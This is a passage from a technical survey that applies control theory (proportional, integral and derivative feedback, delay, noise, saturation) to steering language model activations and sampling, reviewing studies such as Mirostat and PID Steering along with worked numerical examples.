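In every case the ratio was above 1 at some doses and below 1 at others, so a tester could report that the agent setting strengthens or weakens steering, depending on the dose. The curve with the lower midpoint starts to rise while the other is still near zero, so the ratio is far from 1 at those doses. At high doses both curves have leveled off, and the ratio is close to 1 regardless of their midpoints.

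For example, Llama needed 21% more steering to reach its midpoint in the agent setting, and the larger Qwen model, steered toward refusal, needed 37% less. Yet the ratio was 1.00 for Llama at a dose of 9 and 1.04 for Qwen at a dose of 53, which looks like near-perfect transfer in both cases. The ratio also doesn't measure coherence.

In nine of the ten curves that Pinto could check, the midpoint was clearly below the dose at which coherence had fallen halfway, so the behavior changed before the text broke down. Doses that are too high can distort the fitted curve, as happened when OLMo 2 7B was steered to refuse more. In the agent setting, the measured effect rose almost to its maximum at a dose of 30, then fell to zero at 43, where only 2 of 200 responses were still coherent. Fitting the curve through that last point gave a midpoint 20 units higher than in chat, even though the raw data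 crossed the halfway level at a dose 3.6 units lower than in chat. Pinto excluded this case.

A collapse like this can reverse the direction of the feedback. If a loop raises the dose whenever refusals become rarer, and they become rarer because the model is producing gibberish, each increase makes the problem worse.

There is good evidence that potency varies between settings, but weaker evidence that it can either increase or decrease when a model runs as an agent. Llama was the only valid case that clearly needed more steering as an agent, and the confidence interval for the difference includes zero when doses above the usable range are excluded. The chat prompt also included an instruction to comply that the agent prompt lacked, so the scaffold may not account for all of the shift. Pinto had predicted that Gemma 3 12B would need more steering as an agent, but it needed 38% less. Because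 there is no reliable way to predict the shift, designers have to measure the response curve in the setting where the loop will run.

### Directions that can be read but not steered

Many directions have no useful dose, even when they come from an accurate probe. The largest test is in *Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026), which used Pythia, a family of open models released in 2023. Xun gave short tasks with known answers to six sizes of Pythia, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight training checkpoints each. In all 48 combinations of size and checkpoint, a linear probe read the target variable from the activations with an AUROC of at least 0.990.

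Xun then added the probe's direction, scaled to length one, at the layer the probe read, and measured how much the model's raw score for the designated answer changed relative to the best alternative. Xun compared this change with the change from random edits of equal length. In 43 of the 48 combinations, the effect was within two standard deviations of the random average. In four of the other five, all within the first 2,000 training steps, the edit moved the score the wrong way. In the fifth, the 12-billion-parameter model at step 8,000, it moved the score the right way. By chance alone, about two of 48 results would fall more than two standard deviations from the average.

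By the last checkpoint, the 2.8-billion-parameter model's own answer scores had an AUROC of 0.968, so an inability to do the tasks doesn't fully explain the later failures. Information about the answer was reaching the output, but pushing along the probe's direction had no detectable effect.

Xun tested one kind of edit at one site, on base models not trained to follow instructions. The main comparison used a strength of 1, whereas Pinto's midpoints ranged from 4.8 to 2,320. Strengths are not comparable between models, and Xun reports flat curves at every strength tested, so this difference doesn't show that Xun's edits were too weak. A more serious limit is that random edits had larger effects in larger models. At 6.9 and 12 billion parameters, the typical random effect was bigger than the largest steering effect in the study, so the experiment could have missed a small real steering effect.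 A repeat on two sizes of OLMo 2 found a weaker version of the same pattern.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined a direction that does affect behavior. They told Gemma 2 9B to answer factual true-or-false questions deceptively, and used a probe that separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98. Removing the probe's whole direction from the activations changed 18.1% of the answers.

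Tiwari and colleagues then used a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few *features* drawn from a large learned set, to investigate which features produced this effect. Removing the 16 features most closely aligned with the probe changed about 6% of answers. Among features that ranked highly both for alignment with the probe and for the model's sensitivity to them, removing 16 changed 13% of answers and removing 54 changed 27%. Removing random features changed 1%. The features aligned with the probe alone moved its reading about five times as much as the features that ranked highly on both, so a controller acting on them would improve its signal a lot but the answers only a little.

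One reason a good probe can find the wrong features is that accuracy alone does not single out one direction. Tiwari and colleagues give an example when explaining why they left a second probe, a logistic regression, out of their main analysis. Its accuracy on the training data was between 98% and 100% at every setting of *regularization*, a penalty on large weights, but the features with the largest weights changed almost completely between the weakest and strongest settings.

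The study covers one model and one layer, and it removes features, whereas most steering adds them. Removing 16 shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The experiment shows that the features affect the output, but not that a controller could use them to make the model honest.

Steering a model toward correct answers may be especially hard. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) studied a model that runs its layers four times for each token. A probe on the first 48 tokens of reasoning predicted whether the answer would be right, with an AUROC of 0.758. Kirin then tried seven ways of choosing a steering direction, including the probe's weights, the difference between successful and unsuccessful answers, and small networks trained for the purpose. Steering changed the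 outputs, but none of the seven methods consistently produced more correct answers. The evaluations were small, and one had only 12 tasks.

In contrast to these failures, Taimeskhanov and colleagues steered eleven models successfully, and both Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues and Skifstad and colleagues reduced toxicity. The successful vectors mostly came from contrasting two kinds of text, and they targeted properties such as tone and topic that a small shift in word choice can produce. A wrong proof needs different corrections at different steps, and a single direction may not supply them. This explanation for the failures is plausible but untested, since the studies also differ in models, doses and measures of success.

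A loop can steer along a different direction from the one it reads. The designer can keep an accurate probe as the sensor and choose the steering vector by its measured effect on the text. If the two directions are nearly perpendicular, this also reduces the problem of the correction directly changing the probe's score.

### Whether the setpoint can be reached

A vector may affect the behavior but still be too weak to bring it to the setpoint. In control theory, the *reachable set* from a starting state is every measured value that some permitted input can produce. A system is *controllable* over a range of values if it can reach all of them from every starting state. For a language model, the starting state is the conversation so far, and the input can be a prompt, a steering vector or anything else the designer can adjust.

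Two groups applied these ideas to prompting in 2023. In *Taming AI Bots*, Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues (2023) argued that a well-trained model can reach any meaningful state with some small probability. They also derived conditions for reaching a state almost certainly, which is close to what a controller needs.

Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, measured reachability for a single token. They took 5,000 Wikipedia passages, each 8 to 32 tokens long, and searched for a short prompt that would make the model's top prediction match the token that came next in the passage. With at most 10 prompt tokens, they succeeded over 97% of the time on three models. When the targets were the 75 tokens each model ranked most likely, the success rate was at least 85%. When they drew targets evenly from the model's whole ranking of tokens, the rate fell to 46% on Falcon 7B.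 These figures are lower bounds, because a failed search doesn't prove that no such prompt exists.

More recent results are less encouraging. Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, estimate reachable sets by sampling. They divide the range of the measurement into *N* bins, try randomly chosen inputs, and record which bins the outputs land in. If an output lands in a particular bin with probability at least *p*, then *m* samples all miss it with probability at most (1 − *p*)^*m*. To keep the chance of missing any such bin below *δ*, the tester needs

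*m* ≥ log(*δ*/*N*) / log(1 − *p*)

With ten bins and both *p* and *δ* at 5%, that is 104 samples. The tester repeats this from many opening prompts and keeps only the bins reached from every one. With enough openings, these bins approximate the set of values that nearly all conversations can reach.

One task was to write a story with a requested formality between 0 and 1, as scored by a classifier. After each attempt, the model received an automatic message with the story's score, the requested score, and whether the story was too formal or too informal. The model thus acted as its own controller from one draft to the next. None of three models with 3 or 4 billion parameters could reach the whole range within five turns. With five examples in the first request, Qwen3 4B and Gemma 3 4B could, but SmolLM3 3B still could not. The stories often overshot the target instead of converging on it,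 even though the message contained the exact error.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that models are rarely controllable on simple tasks, but the results depended heavily on the task. Gemma 3 4B did almost perfectly when asked for an odd or even number or for a string of a given length. Larger models reached more of the range, but Qwen3 14B still missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for random guessing. All of these models are much smaller than the leading models of late 2026, and the guarantees apply only to the inputs, openings and scoring method tested.

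The two studies do not conflict, because they tested different kinds of control. Bhargava and colleagues had to control only one token, and their search could tailor a prompt to each passage, including strings of tokens that no user would type. Cheng and colleagues used ordinary requests from fixed templates to control a property of a whole story, and this had to work from nearly every opening. They checked by hand that the model could produce the requested formality values with some input, including both extremes, but the inputs under test did not produce them reliably.

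A feedback loop is in the second situation, since it can use only the inputs its actuator provides. Its designer can run the same sampling test with a steering vector by drawing doses from the usable range and recording the model's behavior on many prompts. The setpoint should be a value that the behavior can reach on nearly all the prompts. On the rest, the controller will reach the limit of its range and leave a steady-state error that better tuning cannot remove.

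## Setting the size of the correction: gain, delay, noise and saturation

Once testing has shown that the actuator can reach the setpoint, the designer still needs a rule that turns each error into a steering strength. A plant with invented numbers is enough to show how such rules succeed and fail. Let *p* be the measured probability of the wanted behavior, for instance that the next sentence of a reply will be polite, and let *a* be the steering strength. At each step,

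*p*ₜ = 0.6 *p*ₜ₋₁ + 0.1 *a*ₜ + 0.08

The first term keeps 60% of the previous value, because the text already written influences what follows. Each unit of steering adds 0.1, and the constant 0.08 is the model's own tendency on this prompt. Hashmi and colleagues analyze their diffusion-model experiment with an equation of this form, and several results below are special cases of their results.

With a constant strength, *p* stops changing when *p*ₜ equals *p*ₜ₋₁, which gives

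*p* = 0.2 + 0.25 *a*

So *p* settles at 0.2 without steering, and a setpoint of 0.8 needs *a* = 2.4. An open-loop controller could apply 2.4 throughout. The gap to 0.8 would then shrink by 40% per step, taking *p* from 0.2 to 0.44, then 0.58, then 0.67. A short answer has fewer steps, so it needs a larger *a*. Reaching 0.8 in three steps takes 3.06, and reaching it in one takes 6.

The main weakness of the fixed dose is that 2.4 is right only for this prompt. If the conversation turns to a subject on which the model is less polite and the constant falls from 0.08 to 0.04, the same dose leaves *p* at 0.7.

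### Proportional control

The simplest feedback rule makes the steering strength proportional to the error, with gain *K*:

*a*ₜ = *K* (0.8 − *p*ₜ₋₁)

Substituting this into the plant equation gives

*p*ₜ = (0.6 − 0.1*K*) *p*ₜ₋₁ + 0.08*K* + 0.08

As before, setting *p*ₜ equal to *p*ₜ₋₁ gives the final value, 0.8(*K* + 1)/(*K* + 4). Each step multiplies the distance from that value by *r* = 0.6 − 0.1*K*, so *p* approaches it from one side if *r* is positive and alternates between sides if *r* is negative. The table starts from *p* = 0.2.

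| Gain *K* | Factor *r* | First four values of *p* | Final value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.380, 0.434, 0.450, 0.455 | 0.457 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.560, 0.560, 0.560, 0.560 | 0.560 |
| 12 | −0.6 | 0.920, 0.488, 0.747, 0.592 | 0.650 |

None of these gains brings *p* up to 0.8, for the same reason that the cruise control stayed below its set speed on the hill. At *K* = 3, the remaining error of 0.343 produces a strength of 1.03, just enough to hold *p* at 0.457. Babu, Kotevska and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models*, expect the same leftover error when steering a robot, because the model keeps pulling the robot's movements back toward those it learned in training.

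A higher gain shrinks the error but also makes *r* more negative. Above *K* = 16, *r* is below −1 and each swing is larger than the one before. Just under that limit the final value is still 0.68, so no stable proportional controller settles within 0.12 of the setpoint.

One remedy is to add a fixed dose, which engineers call *feedforward*, to the feedback. With *a*ₜ = 2.4 + 3(0.8 − *p*ₜ₋₁), *p* settles at exactly 0.8. When the constant falls to 0.04, *p* drops to 0.74, a smaller drop than with the fixed dose alone. Feedforward removes the error completely only if the designer knows the plant's response exactly and there are no disturbances (Åström and Murray, *Feedback Systems*, 2020).

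### What delay does to the limit

Suppose the reading arrives one step later, so that the controller has to use *p*ₜ₋₂. The equation for deviations from the final value becomes

*x*ₜ = 0.6 *x*ₜ₋₁ − 0.1*K* *x*ₜ₋₂

To see whether deviations die out, try a solution in which each is *λ* times the last. This requires

*λ*² − 0.6*λ* + 0.1*K* = 0

The loop is stable if both roots are smaller than 1 in size. For gains above 0.9, the roots are a complex pair whose product is 0.1*K*, so each has size √(0.1*K*) and the loop is stable only below *K* = 10. At *K* = 12, which was stable before, the swings now grow by about 10% per step. The equation gives *p* = 1.35 by the second step, but a probability can't exceed 1, so a real loop would swing between its limits instead.

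Another step of delay lowers the gain limit to 7.4, and a classifier whose output arrives 20 tokens late lowers it to about 4.1. A gain below 4 is stable for any delay, because the feedback is weaker than the plant's own tendency to return to rest, but it gives a final value below 0.5.

### Adding up past errors

An integral term lets the controller keep steering after the error has gone. Let *e*ₜ = 0.8 − *p*ₜ₋₁ be the error available at step *t*, and let *I*ₜ be the sum of all errors so far. With an integral gain *G*, the rule is

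*a*ₜ = *K* *e*ₜ + *G* *I*ₜ

Åström and Murray give a short proof that integral feedback removes the steady-state error. If the loop settles, the steering strength and the error are both constant, so the accumulated error must also be constant. The accumulated error can stay constant only if the error being added to it is zero. The argument also holds for nonlinear plants, provided a steady state exists.

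Finding the stable gains takes a little more algebra. Subtracting the plant equation for one step from that for the next removes the constant 0.08 and leaves

*e*ₜ₊₁ = (1.6 − 0.1*K* − 0.1*G*) *e*ₜ − (0.6 − 0.1*K*) *e*ₜ₋₁

Again trying errors that multiply by *λ* at each step gives

*λ*² − (1.6 − 0.1*K* − 0.1*G*) *λ* + (0.6 − 0.1*K*) = 0

Both roots are smaller than 1 in size exactly when the left side is positive at *λ* = 1 and at *λ* = −1, and its last term lies between −1 and 1. The condition at *λ* = 1 reduces to *G* > 0, and the one at *λ* = −1 to *G* < 32 − 2*K*. The last term requires *K* to be between −4 and 16. Negative proportional gains are of no practical use, so the useful range is

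0 ≤ *K* < 16 and 0 < *G* < 32 − 2*K*

With *K* = 3 and *G* = 2, the error halves at every step. From 0.2, *p* goes to 0.5, 0.65, 0.725 and 0.7625, while the steering strength starts at 3.0 and falls toward 2.4. The accumulated error settles at 1.2, which, multiplied by the integral gain, gives the required strength of 2.4. If the constant in the plant falls to 0.04, the same rule reaches the new required strength of 2.8 without retuning.

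Integral control is much more sensitive to delay. At *K* = 3, one extra step of delay lowers the limit on *G* from 26 to 4.9. The gains that previously brought *p* smoothly to the setpoint now make it overshoot to 0.95 before returning.

Designers who have no equation for the plant can find starting gains by experiment. Åström and Murray describe a method that John Ziegler and Nathaniel Nichols published in 1942. The designer uses proportional control alone and raises the gain until the loop oscillates steadily, then calculates *K* and *G* from that critical gain and the period of the oscillation. Here the critical gain is 16 and the period is two steps, which gives *K* = 7.2 and *G* = 4.3. Åström and Murray consider these rules too aggressive, and their revised version gives *K* = 2.6 and *G* = 2.7. Both sets of rules were made for plants that change continuously, so they give only a first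 guess for a token-by-token loop.

### Reacting to the trend

The derivative term adds *D*(*e*ₜ − *e*ₜ₋₁), the latest change in the error times a gain *D*. If the error is falling fast, the term reduces the correction before *p* reaches the setpoint. It is zero when the error is constant, so it does not change the final value. In the delayed loop with *K* = 3 and *G* = 2, setting *D* = 2 reduces the peak from 0.95 to 0.89.

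The derivative term can also make things worse. In the proportional loop without extra delay, setting *D* = 2 lowers the limit on *K* from 16 to 12, because that plant responds so quickly that the last change in *p* poorly predicts the next one.

Noise is a bigger problem. Suppose each reading has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The difference between two readings contains both errors, so its standard deviation is 0.1 × √2, or about 0.14. If the true value of *p* changes by only 0.01 per step, the derivative term responds almost entirely to noise.

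The usual remedy for noise in the derivative term is to smooth the signal before taking differences, although smoothing makes the loop react later. Babu and colleagues kept all three gains low because noise in the error affected the derivative term most. Many engineers leave out the derivative term. Åström and Murray cite a survey of more than 100 boiler and turbine units in Guangdong, China, in which 94.4% of the controllers used only the proportional and integral terms and 3.7% used all three. Nguyen and colleagues apply the three terms across a model's layers instead of across time.

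### Noise and bias in the reading

Noise also passes through the proportional term. At each step the controller turns a random error *n* in the reading into an unwanted change of −0.1*K* *n* in *p*, and a fraction *r* of the previous disturbance remains. If the readings have standard deviation *σ*, the resulting standard deviation of *p* is

0.1*K* *σ* / √(1 − *r*²)

For *σ* = 0.1 this is 0.03 at *K* = 3 and 0.15 at *K* = 12, so the high-gain loop makes the behavior noisier than the sensor. The controller with *K* = 3 and *G* = 2 gives 0.06. With a constant dose, errors in the reading don't affect *p*.

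A noisy loop also damages the text more, because its steering strength varies. At *K* = 12 the strength averages 1.8, with a standard deviation of 2.2. If damage still grows with the square of the strength in this range, the varying strength does 2.4 times as much damage as a constant 1.8. At *K* = 3 it does only 9% more damage than a constant strength with the same average.

Averaging the last five readings would cut their noise from 0.1 to 0.045, at the cost of about two steps of delay.

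Suppose instead that the sensor always reads 0.2 too high. An integral controller raises the steering until the reading is 0.8, when the true value is 0.6. The logged error is zero, and no choice of gains would change the result, because the controller corrects the reading rather than the behavior. The fixed dose of 2.4 does better because it holds *p* at 0.8 regardless of the sensor reading. But a designer who used the same faulty sensor to choose the fixed dose would have chosen the wrong one.

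The bias may depend on the steering. If each unit of steering directly raises the reading by 0.1, as can happen when the steering vector and the probe point in similar directions, the integral controller stops at a strength of 1.71, where the true *p* is 0.63. The model would appear to have needed less steering than expected.

Hashmi and colleagues found a measurement error in the opposite direction. Their sensor measured the probability of only the capital form of an answer letter, but one steering vector made the model answer in lowercase. The reading stayed near zero even after the model gave the target answer, so the controller kept accumulating error. Counting both forms reduced the average steering strength from 4.56 to 3.60.

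### Saturation and windup

Real controllers limit the steering strength. Babu and colleagues kept it between 0 and 20 because stronger steering made the robot fail more of its tasks. With a limit of 2 in the worked example, *p* can't exceed 0.2 + 0.25 × 2 = 0.7, so an error of at least 0.1 remains at every step.

The accumulated error keeps growing while the actuator is at its limit, which is called windup. With *K* = 3 and *G* = 2, it reaches 6.25 after 50 steps, and the controller computes a strength of 12.8 although the actuator can supply only 2.

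The accumulated error causes harm later, when the model needs less steering. Suppose that at step 51 the conversation moves to a subject on which the model is more polite without steering, and the constant rises from 0.08 to 0.16. The right strength is now 1.6, which is within the limit. But the controller must first reduce its accumulated error, which it can do only while *p* is above the setpoint. The steering therefore stays at 2 for another 56 steps, with *p* at about 0.9 for most of them. A short reply would end before the loop recovered.

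The standard safeguard is to stop accumulating error while the actuator is at its limit. If the calculated command is outside the permitted range, the controller applies the nearest permitted strength and leaves the accumulated error unchanged. In the example, the accumulated error stops at 0.76 instead of reaching 6.25. After the change of subject, *p* rises to 0.78, then 0.79, and settles at 0.8 without overshooting.

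Hashmi and colleagues use this method. Åström and Murray describe another, in which the controller subtracts from the sum an amount proportional to the difference between the command and what the actuator delivered. A fixed limit on the sum is simpler still. None of these methods makes the actuator stronger, so *p* stays at or just below 0.7 until the subject changes, with or without them.

### Mirostat: holding the surprise of a text steady

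*Mirostat* (Basu, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2020), one of the first token-to-token loops for language models, used only an integral term. It was designed to control how predictable a text is, and it measured the *surprise* of each token, −log₂ of the probability the model gave it. A token with a probability of one in eight has a surprise of 3 bits.

Text generators of the time commonly used fixed cutoffs, such as sampling only from the *k* most probable tokens. In 900-token texts from GPT-2, a small model released in 2019, strict cutoffs made the average surprise fall as the text went on, and the model began to repeat itself. Basu and colleagues call this the boredom trap. With loose cutoffs, surprise rose and the text became incoherent, which they call the confusion trap.

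Mirostat adjusts the cutoff after every token. In its simpler version, the sampler removes all tokens with a surprise above a ceiling *μ*, draws one of the rest, and updates the ceiling:

*μ* ← *μ* + *η* (*τ* − surprise of the chosen token)

Here *τ* is the target and *η* is the gain. The ceiling *μ* starts at 2*τ*. Each update adds the latest error to the earlier ones, so *μ* is an accumulated error and the rule is integral control without a proportional term.

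Adding up the updates over *n* tokens shows why this controls the average:

average surprise = *τ* + (*μ*₀ − *μ*ₙ) / (*η* *n*)

As long as the ceiling stays within some range, the second term shrinks as the text gets longer. For example, if the target is 3, the gain is 0.1 and the ceiling falls from 6 to 4 over 200 tokens, the average is 3.1. The equation holds for any model. In the experiments, the average came close to the target within a few tokens and stayed there.

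The actuator saturates at high targets. Mirostat can only remove improbable tokens, and GPT-2's surprise with nothing removed was about 5 bits, so raising the ceiling cannot push surprise above that level. The published procedure puts no upper limit on the ceiling, *μ*. With a target of 6 bits, *μ* would keep rising, and if the text later became more surprising, the sampler would take a long time to bring the surprise back down.

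Basu and colleagues also tried feeding back the average surprise of the whole text so far, the quantity they wanted to control, but it worked poorly. They attribute this to the average being too smooth to show the current state of the text, whereas the surprise of individual tokens changes abruptly. A whole-text average also lags more as the text grows, which adds delay to a loop whose only term is already slow.

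Basu and colleagues had 43 people rate nine passages to check whether the target mattered to readers. Passages with an average surprise of 3 got the best ratings. Passages made with an ordinary fixed cutoff were rated about as highly when their surprise was the same, but Basu and colleagues had to try several cutoffs to produce them, while the loop reached a chosen level without trial and error. Each combination of method and level had only one passage, so the ratings are weak evidence that 3 is the best target.

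*Top-H Decoding* (2025), which limits randomness with a bound recomputed at each token, beat Mirostat in all nine settings of a conversation benchmark and in seven of nine on difficult science questions, with Mirostat's target fixed at 3. *p-less Sampling* (2025) criticizes feedback on surprise for needing a target and a gain tuned to each task and model. Mirostat is still available in llama-cpp-d, an interface to a popular program for running models locally, where *SamplerChain.mirostatV2* (2026) has a default target of 5.0. That default would saturate the loop from the start for any model whose unrestricted text averages less than 5 bits of surprise per token.

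A more recent proposal in *Entropic-Time Inference* (2026) adjusts the sampling temperature, which makes the token probabilities more or less even. Its signal is *entropy*, the average surprise the model expects at the next token. The update rule is

*T* ← *T* · exp(*η* (*H* − *H*\*))

*H* is the entropy, *H*\* its target and *T* the temperature, which the controller keeps between two limits. As printed, the rule has the wrong sign. With a positive gain, entropy above the target raises the temperature, which raises the entropy further until the temperature reaches its upper limit. The paper's claim that the loop is stable can hold only if the sign is reversed. The same runaway feedback occurs in the worked example if the proportional gain is below −4.

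### A music model with a threshold

In *Closing the Loop*, Prokopiou, Vikatos and colleagues (2026) found a different actuator problem in a model that writes music as a sequence of notes. To raise the pitch, they convert the activation at one layer into 4,096 sparse autoencoder features, add a steering vector, and keep only the 128 largest features. Small additions don't make it into the top 128, so steering had no effect below a strength of about 1. When they raised the strength gradually from zero, the music stayed the same and then changed abruptly.

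A threshold like this can stop proportional control from working. Suppose strengths below 1 have no effect in the worked example. With *K* = 1, the initial error of 0.6 gives a strength of 0.6, so *p* stays at 0.2 and the error never changes. Adding an integral term with *G* = 0.5 gives a strength of 0.9 at the first step and 1.2 at the second, which is above the threshold.

The music controller works the same way. Its signal is the average size of the 32 features with the largest weights in the steering vector, and its setpoint rises smoothly over 64 steps. The controller uses proportional, integral and derivative terms, and it limits the strength to between 0 and 3 and the accumulated error to between −10 and 10. While the features stay near zero, the error accumulates and the strength rises until the features appear. With proportional control alone, the average strength was 0.664, below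 the threshold. Adding the integral term raised it to 1.136, and adding the derivative term raised it slightly more, to 1.158.

The signal measures internal features, not pitch, so the pitch of the finished music is an independent check. It averaged 68.8 semitones without steering, 72.3 with a constant strength of 3, and 72.7 with the loop at an average strength of 1.15. The loop's music was also slightly closer to the training pieces in harmony and rhythm, although the confidence intervals overlap. A rule that always used the smallest strength needed to activate one feature barely steered the music, so just passing the threshold was not enough.

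Performance didn't depend on exact gains. When Prokopiou and colleagues varied the proportional and integral gains separately from half to twice their chosen values, the average pitch stayed between 72.8 and 75.1 semitones. The speed of the setpoint change mattered more. When the setpoint rose in 16 steps instead of 64, the accumulated error grew too quickly, and the music was much worse by their quality measure.

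Because the constant strength was almost three times the loop's average, the pitch comparison doesn't show whether feedback helped or whether a weaker constant strength would have worked as well. When the goal was longer notes, Prokopiou and colleagues did test a constant strength equal to the loop's average of about 1, and the loop did worse. The constant strength lengthened notes to 21.2 time units, compared with 18.9 for the loop, and 91.3% of its notes fit the scale of the piece, compared with 84.7% for the loop. Updating the strength only every 4, 8 or 16 steps didn't help, so rapid changes from note to note were not the cause. Prokopiou and colleagues attribute the damage to the wide range of strengths the loop used within each piece.

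### Where the linear model breaks down

The worked example assumes that one unit of steering always adds 0.1 to *p*. On an S-shaped response curve, a unit can add about eight times as much in the middle as at the bottom. By Hashmi and colleagues' general formula, the loop with *K* = 3 and *G* = 2 is stable only while a unit of steering adds less than 0.4. A designer who measured 0.1 at the bottom of such a curve would therefore have an unstable loop in the middle, where a unit can add about 0.8.

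Lower gains avoid this but correct the error more slowly. With *K* = 1 and *G* = 0.5, the loop is stable on both parts, but on the flat part the error eventually shrinks by only about 12% per step instead of halving. Alternatively, the controller can work with the logarithm of the odds, which turns an ideal S-shaped curve into a straight line but also turns small errors in readings near 0 or 1 into large ones.

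The model also sums up all the earlier text in one number, 0.6, which Hashmi and colleagues assume is always less than 1. The boredom trap suggests that real text can violate this assumption, since repetition makes further repetition more likely. If the number were 1.05, any deviation would grow by 5% per step, and no constant dose could hold *p* at the setpoint for long. Proportional feedback with a gain between 0.5 and 20.5 would stop the growth, provided it acts before the repetition has set in.

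Finally, the equation leaves out the randomness of sampling, where the choice of a single word can change the rest of a reply. The proof that integral control removes the error also assumes that the loop eventually settles. A long story may change subject several times before that happens, and a one-word answer ends before the loop can settle.

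## Correcting activations from layer to layer

The worked example in the last section moved one step per token. A controller can also act dozens of times before the model produces a single token, by treating each layer as a step in time. If *x*ₖ is the activation that enters layer *k*, *f*ₖ is the function that layer computes, and *u*ₖ is the steering vector the controller adds, then

*x*ₖ₊₁ = *f*ₖ(*x*ₖ + *u*ₖ)

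In some ways, activations are easier to control than text. Anyone who has the weights can calculate how each layer will respond to a small change, the controller can read every activation exactly, and the computation is deterministic until the sampler draws a token. But every layer computes a different function, and the loop has only a few dozen steps to settle.

### Steering methods as proportional controllers

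Nguyen and colleagues reinterpret existing steering methods in these terms. Their setpoint at each layer is the average activation on prompts with the desired property, and their measured value is the average activation on prompts without it. The difference between these averages, *e*ₖ, is both the error and the usual steering vector. Adding a multiple of it, *u*ₖ = *K e*ₖ, is therefore proportional control with gain *K*.

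They fit three established methods into this scheme. Activation addition measures the gaps in the unsteered model and adds a multiple of them. Mean activation transport, or Mean-AcT, can measure them in sequence. It steers the training prompts at the first layer, measures the gap that remains at the second, steers there, and continues upward, so each vector allows for the effect of the ones before it. Directional ablation removes a feature instead of adding one. With a direction *v* of length one, it replaces *x* with

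*x* − (*v* · *x*) *v* = *x* + (0 − *v* · *x*) *v*

The right-hand side is a proportional controller for the feature strength, with a setpoint of zero and a gain of 1.

PID Steering, the Nguyen group's own method, adds the integral and derivative terms:

*u*ₖ = *K e*ₖ + *G* (*e*₀ + *e*₁ + … + *e*ₖ₋₁) + *D* (*e*ₖ − *e*ₖ₋₁)

The terms do the same jobs as before, except that the sum and the difference run over layers instead of tokens.

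### The error that proportional steering leaves

To predict how the gap changes with depth, Nguyen and colleagues approximate each layer as linear near the desired activations. A layer's *Jacobian* is a matrix that gives the change in each output number per unit change in each input number. If *A*ₖ is the Jacobian of layer *k*, averaged over the desired prompts, the average gap follows

*e*ₖ₊₁ = *A*ₖ(*e*ₖ − *u*ₖ) + *w*ₖ

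The disturbance *w*ₖ exists because prompts differ. A pair of prompts may have an unusual gap and also pass through the layer in an unusual way, and the product of those two deviations does not average out to zero. The disturbance also includes the error from the linear approximation.

Under proportional control, *u*ₖ = *K e*ₖ and the equation becomes

*e*ₖ₊₁ = (1 − *K*) *A*ₖ *e*ₖ + *w*ₖ

If the Jacobians and disturbances settle to constant values *A* and *w*, the gap settles at

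*e* = (*I* − (1 − *K*) *A*)⁻¹ *w*

where *I* is the identity matrix. This is zero only if *w* is zero. In one dimension, with *A* = 1 and *w* = 0.1, a gain of 0.5 leaves a gap of 0.2. A gain of 1 cancels the existing gap at every layer, but each layer then adds a new gap of 0.1.

The proposition assumes that no layer amplifies a small change by more than some factor *M*, that the disturbance stays within bounds, and that the gain lies within 1/*M* of 1. For Gemma 2 2B, the integral gains that Nguyen and colleagues list as stable imply an *M* of about 7.4, so the guarantee covers only proportional gains between about 0.86 and 1.14. The formula for the final gap also assumes that the Jacobians and disturbances settle, which they may never do in a trained model with a few dozen different layers. Some gap will probably remain in such a model, but it may vary from layer to layer.

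An integral term can cancel the part of a constant disturbance that lies in directions the layer can produce. However, the published proof that this loop is stable has a sign error in its characteristic equation, and the result does not follow from the stated assumptions. Those assumptions limit how much a layer can stretch the gap but allow a layer to reverse it. If every layer multiplied the gap by −0.5, the integral term would push the wrong way and the error would grow with depth. The same oversight probably explains why the stable range of integral gains for Gemma 2 2B runs from −0.1355 to 0.1355, even though a negative gain would feed errors back with the wrong sign.

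The flaw may not matter much in practice, because Nguyen and colleagues observe that layers tend to preserve the direction of the gap. If layers always preserve it, the result holds for a single direction with a constant Jacobian.

### PID Steering in tests

Nguyen and colleagues first tested the controllers on a Llama 3 model with random weights and 150 layers, enough to show where each controller settles. They measured how much of the average gap still pointed in its original direction. With proportional steering, this amount leveled off above zero. Adding the integral term brought it to zero, but only after it went well past zero to the other side. Adding the derivative term reduced this overshoot. They report the same pattern on Qwen 2.5 3B, a trained model.

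These curves support the theory for the average gap along one direction. They do not show the gap in other directions or any generated text. Overshoot is also a more serious problem in a model of ordinary depth. A swing that takes 40 layers to die out would still be present at the output of Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers.

For the toxicity test, Nguyen and colleagues added the integral and derivative terms to Mean-AcT and called the result PID-AcT. They used a classifier to check the continuations of 1,000 prompts for toxicity. Skifstad and colleagues later reran both methods with their own settings.

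| Model | Tested by | No steering | Mean-AcT | PID-AcT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Nguyen and colleagues | 4.17% | 0.68% | 0.51% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Skifstad and colleagues | 4.16% | 0.50% | 0.86% |
| Llama 3 8B | Nguyen and colleagues | 5.80% | 1.21% | 0.72% |
| Llama 3 8B | Skifstad and colleagues | 5.14% | 0.72% | 0.70% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Skifstad and colleagues | 4.26% | 0.78% | 0.96% |
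| Qwen 2.5 14B | Skifstad and colleagues | 3.26% | 3.64% | 3.52% |

In the original tests, proportional steering accounted for most of the reduction. Adding the integral and derivative terms improved results by about as much as they varied between runs, but a 72-billion-parameter judge model preferred PID-AcT by 3.40% to 3.70% on Gemma and 4.90% to 5.73% on Llama. Accuracy on a general knowledge test fell slightly, from 53.1% without steering to 51.3% on Gemma and from 65.3% to 64.5% on Llama.

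The improvement did not appear in the second set of tests. PID-AcT was slightly worse than Mean-AcT on both Gemma models and about equal on Llama. Neither method reduced toxicity on Qwen, but a method closely related to Mean-AcT reduced it to 0.78%, so poor tuning may explain the failure. Overall, there is little evidence that the extra terms reduce toxicity, even if they shrink the average gap as the theory predicts.

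### Planning ahead with a linear quadratic regulator

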